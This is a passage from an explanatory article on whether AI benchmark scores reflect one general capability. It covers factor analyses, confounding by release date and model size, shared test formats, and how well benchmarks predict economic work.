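| Removing the effect of release date lowers the 74.5% by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, so it narrowly failed |
| The economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | They did not |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | They did with linear methods, but not with tree-based ones |

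The finding that one factor dominates is solid, but the 74.5% figure is less so. Zhu calculated it after extracting three factors, although the standard test supported only one. With one factor, the share would be 100% by definition. When Zhu kept one configuration per model, the share rose to 90.2%.

The standard test, called parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more than a factor from random data of the same size would. The second factor reached 0.91, below the required 1.57. The threshold was high partly because the sample was small, but it would only fall to about 1 with a very large sample. A larger study with the same pattern of scores would therefore also have kept one factor.

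After adjusting for release date, Zhu again found only one factor by the standard test. When Zhu forced three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. But so did Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82) and the knowledge test AA-Omniscience (0.69), both more strongly than τ³-Banking (0.54) and τ²-Bench (0.50). The factor is therefore hard to interpret as a special ability for paid work, and Zhu treats it as exploratory.

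Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Using the simple average of those eleven gave an R² of 0.771. Using three factors instead raised it to 0.808 and reduced the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. With linear methods, which predicted best, this improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance. With tree-based methods, which repeatedly split the models into groups by their scores, the simple average did better than the three factors.

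The three factors improved predictions slightly more, on average, for the other eight benchmarks than for the four economic ones, so their extra information wasn't particularly about economic work. The predictors also included benchmarks closely related to the hidden ones, such as Terminal-Bench Hard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ²-Bench for τ³-Banking. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test.

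Zhu concludes that benchmark designers should run both kinds of analysis, because a benchmark can contain useful extra information without forming a separate factor. For most purposes, though, a single index captured most of the differences between these models.

### Shared progress over time

Scores can rise together because developers improve several unrelated skills at the same time. Here are four invented models:

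| Model | Released | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 | 30% | 40% |
| B | 2025 | 40% | 30% |
| C | 2026 | 60% | 70% |
| D | 2026 | 70% | 60% |

Across all four models, the correlation between mathematics and law scores is 0.8. But in each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law, so someone choosing between C and D would be wrong to infer skill in law from the mathematics score.

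Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Zhu's adjustment for release date lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. The interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so release date may explain almost none of the factor's dominance or a good deal of it.

Model size can have the same effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard, using 19 multiple-choice tests. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. The average correlation between the tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size.

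Kearns argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for size. The evidence is a new statistical model that includes size and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. In this model the two largest factors held 41% and 36%, so neither dominated. But a version that kept the curve and left out size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adjusting for size made little difference.

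Kearns's model also predicted hidden tests better on average than an earlier method, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of the improvement came from one of the 19 tests.

In both studies, the scores still tended to rise together after the adjustment. A defender of general indices can also argue that if newer models are better at mathematics, law and coding, it is reasonable to call them more capable, whatever the cause. That argument works well for someone tracking the field over several years, but it is less helpful to a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month, who needs to know what the scores show apart from their release dates.

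### Tests that share a format

Scores on different tests can also agree because the tests have similar formats. All of Kearns's tests were multiple choice, so a model that handles that format well has an advantage on every one.

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on requests that represent activities listed in O*NET, such as maintaining medical records. Some requests came from real users, and a language model wrote the others. Another model judged all the answers.

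One study compared results from real and artificial requests for 20 activities. The two kinds of test for the same activity had an average correlation of 0.67, while artificial tests for two different sets of activities had an average correlation of 0.86. The source of the requests therefore seems to have affected the rankings more than the activity did.

The 0.86 could instead mean that the same models are good at every activity, and the 0.67 could be lower because of noise in the real requests. The data can't rule this out. Format also can't fully explain the results in Zhu's study, where every pair of the twelve benchmarks was positively correlated even though they ranged from multiple-choice questions to long agent tasks. But all of Zhu's main tests were text-based, so they provide little evidence about whether an ability extends to images or sound.

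### Abilities that developers train for

Factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests cover. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, psychologists took decades to develop a set of tests that covers most aspects of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set. Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are economically valuable and widely used, but developers also have the most reason to train for these.

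Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks, and improving that ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately. An index would summarise the tests equally well in both worlds, but for a task that no developer has trained for, it would be a good guide only in the deep world.

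Epoch found some evidence for the contingent world. One pattern accounted for about half the variation in benchmark scores, but a weaker second pattern combined strong results on agentic tasks with poor results in vision and mathematics. The models that best fitted the second pattern were all versions of Claude, which suggests that Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not brought equal gains elsewhere. However, the second pattern was barely distinguishable from noise, and Epoch estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may have strengthened both patterns.

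A better test would be a task so unusual that no developer has prepared for it. If models with a higher ECI still did better, that would support the deep view. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

Developers have the money to train models on a very wide range of tasks, so capabilities could keep improving broadly even in the contingent world. But each improvement would need its own investment, and a high index score would give little reason to expect success in a field that developers had neglected.

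*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that general intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities there are. Scores can therefore show a strong general factor even if every model is unable to do some important job.

### Predicting tests and predicting work

Most of the predictions that support general indices are of scores on other tests. METR's time horizons come from a set of software tasks, and Zhu's hidden benchmarks came from the same leaderboard as the visible ones.

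Wan and colleagues went slightly further. They wrote 50 requests for each of 43 GDPval occupations and compared models' scores on those requests with the same models' GDPval results for that occupation. The average correlation was 0.67. In most comparisons, the occupation tests predicted GDPval results at least as well as general-purpose benchmarks did. This is encouraging because short answers to a chatbot request are quite different from GDPval's deliverables. The requests cost under $1,000 to produce, while Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's tasks cost over $500,000.

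But with ten models, a measured correlation of 0.67 for a single occupation could reflect a true value anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The ten models were also older and mostly cheap, and Wan and colleagues consider GDPval's tasks better than their own at testing the most capable models. More importantly, GDPval is itself a test, so agreement with it doesn't show that an index predicts whether a model's work will be accepted. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the ECI but were 17 points apart when Epoch graded them on tasks from its own staff's work.

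One reply is that results from real work are scarce and have their own problems, so a single disagreement with them is not enough to dismiss general indices. A convincing check would need many models, several employers and the same acceptance standard for every model.

### Uneven models on a common trend

A strong general trend doesn't mean that every model is equally good at everything. Suppose that a model's score on any test is its general level plus a strength or weakness particular to that test. Across all the models of the past few years, general levels might vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and the particular strengths with one of 8. The expected correlation between two tests is then:

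20² / (20² + 8²) ≈ 0.86

Now take only the best current models. Their general levels are much closer together, with a standard deviation of perhaps 4 points, but their particular strengths vary as much as before:

4² / (4² + 8²) = 0.20

Both calculations use the same tests. In the larger group, a model's general level largely determines its rank on any test. Among the best models, each model's particular strengths matter more, so two models can easily swap places from one test to the next. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, also warn of substantial measurement noise in combined leaderboard scores, which is another reason not to rely on a small lead.

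Ho and colleagues found this kind of unevenness in the gaps between predicted and actual scores. Several Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which tests whether models can recognize places from images. Some Gemini models showed the reverse pattern.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. It does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model at 160, but less well on other tests. These indices can show which current models are unusually strong in a field, but not whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering, because Epoch scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one.
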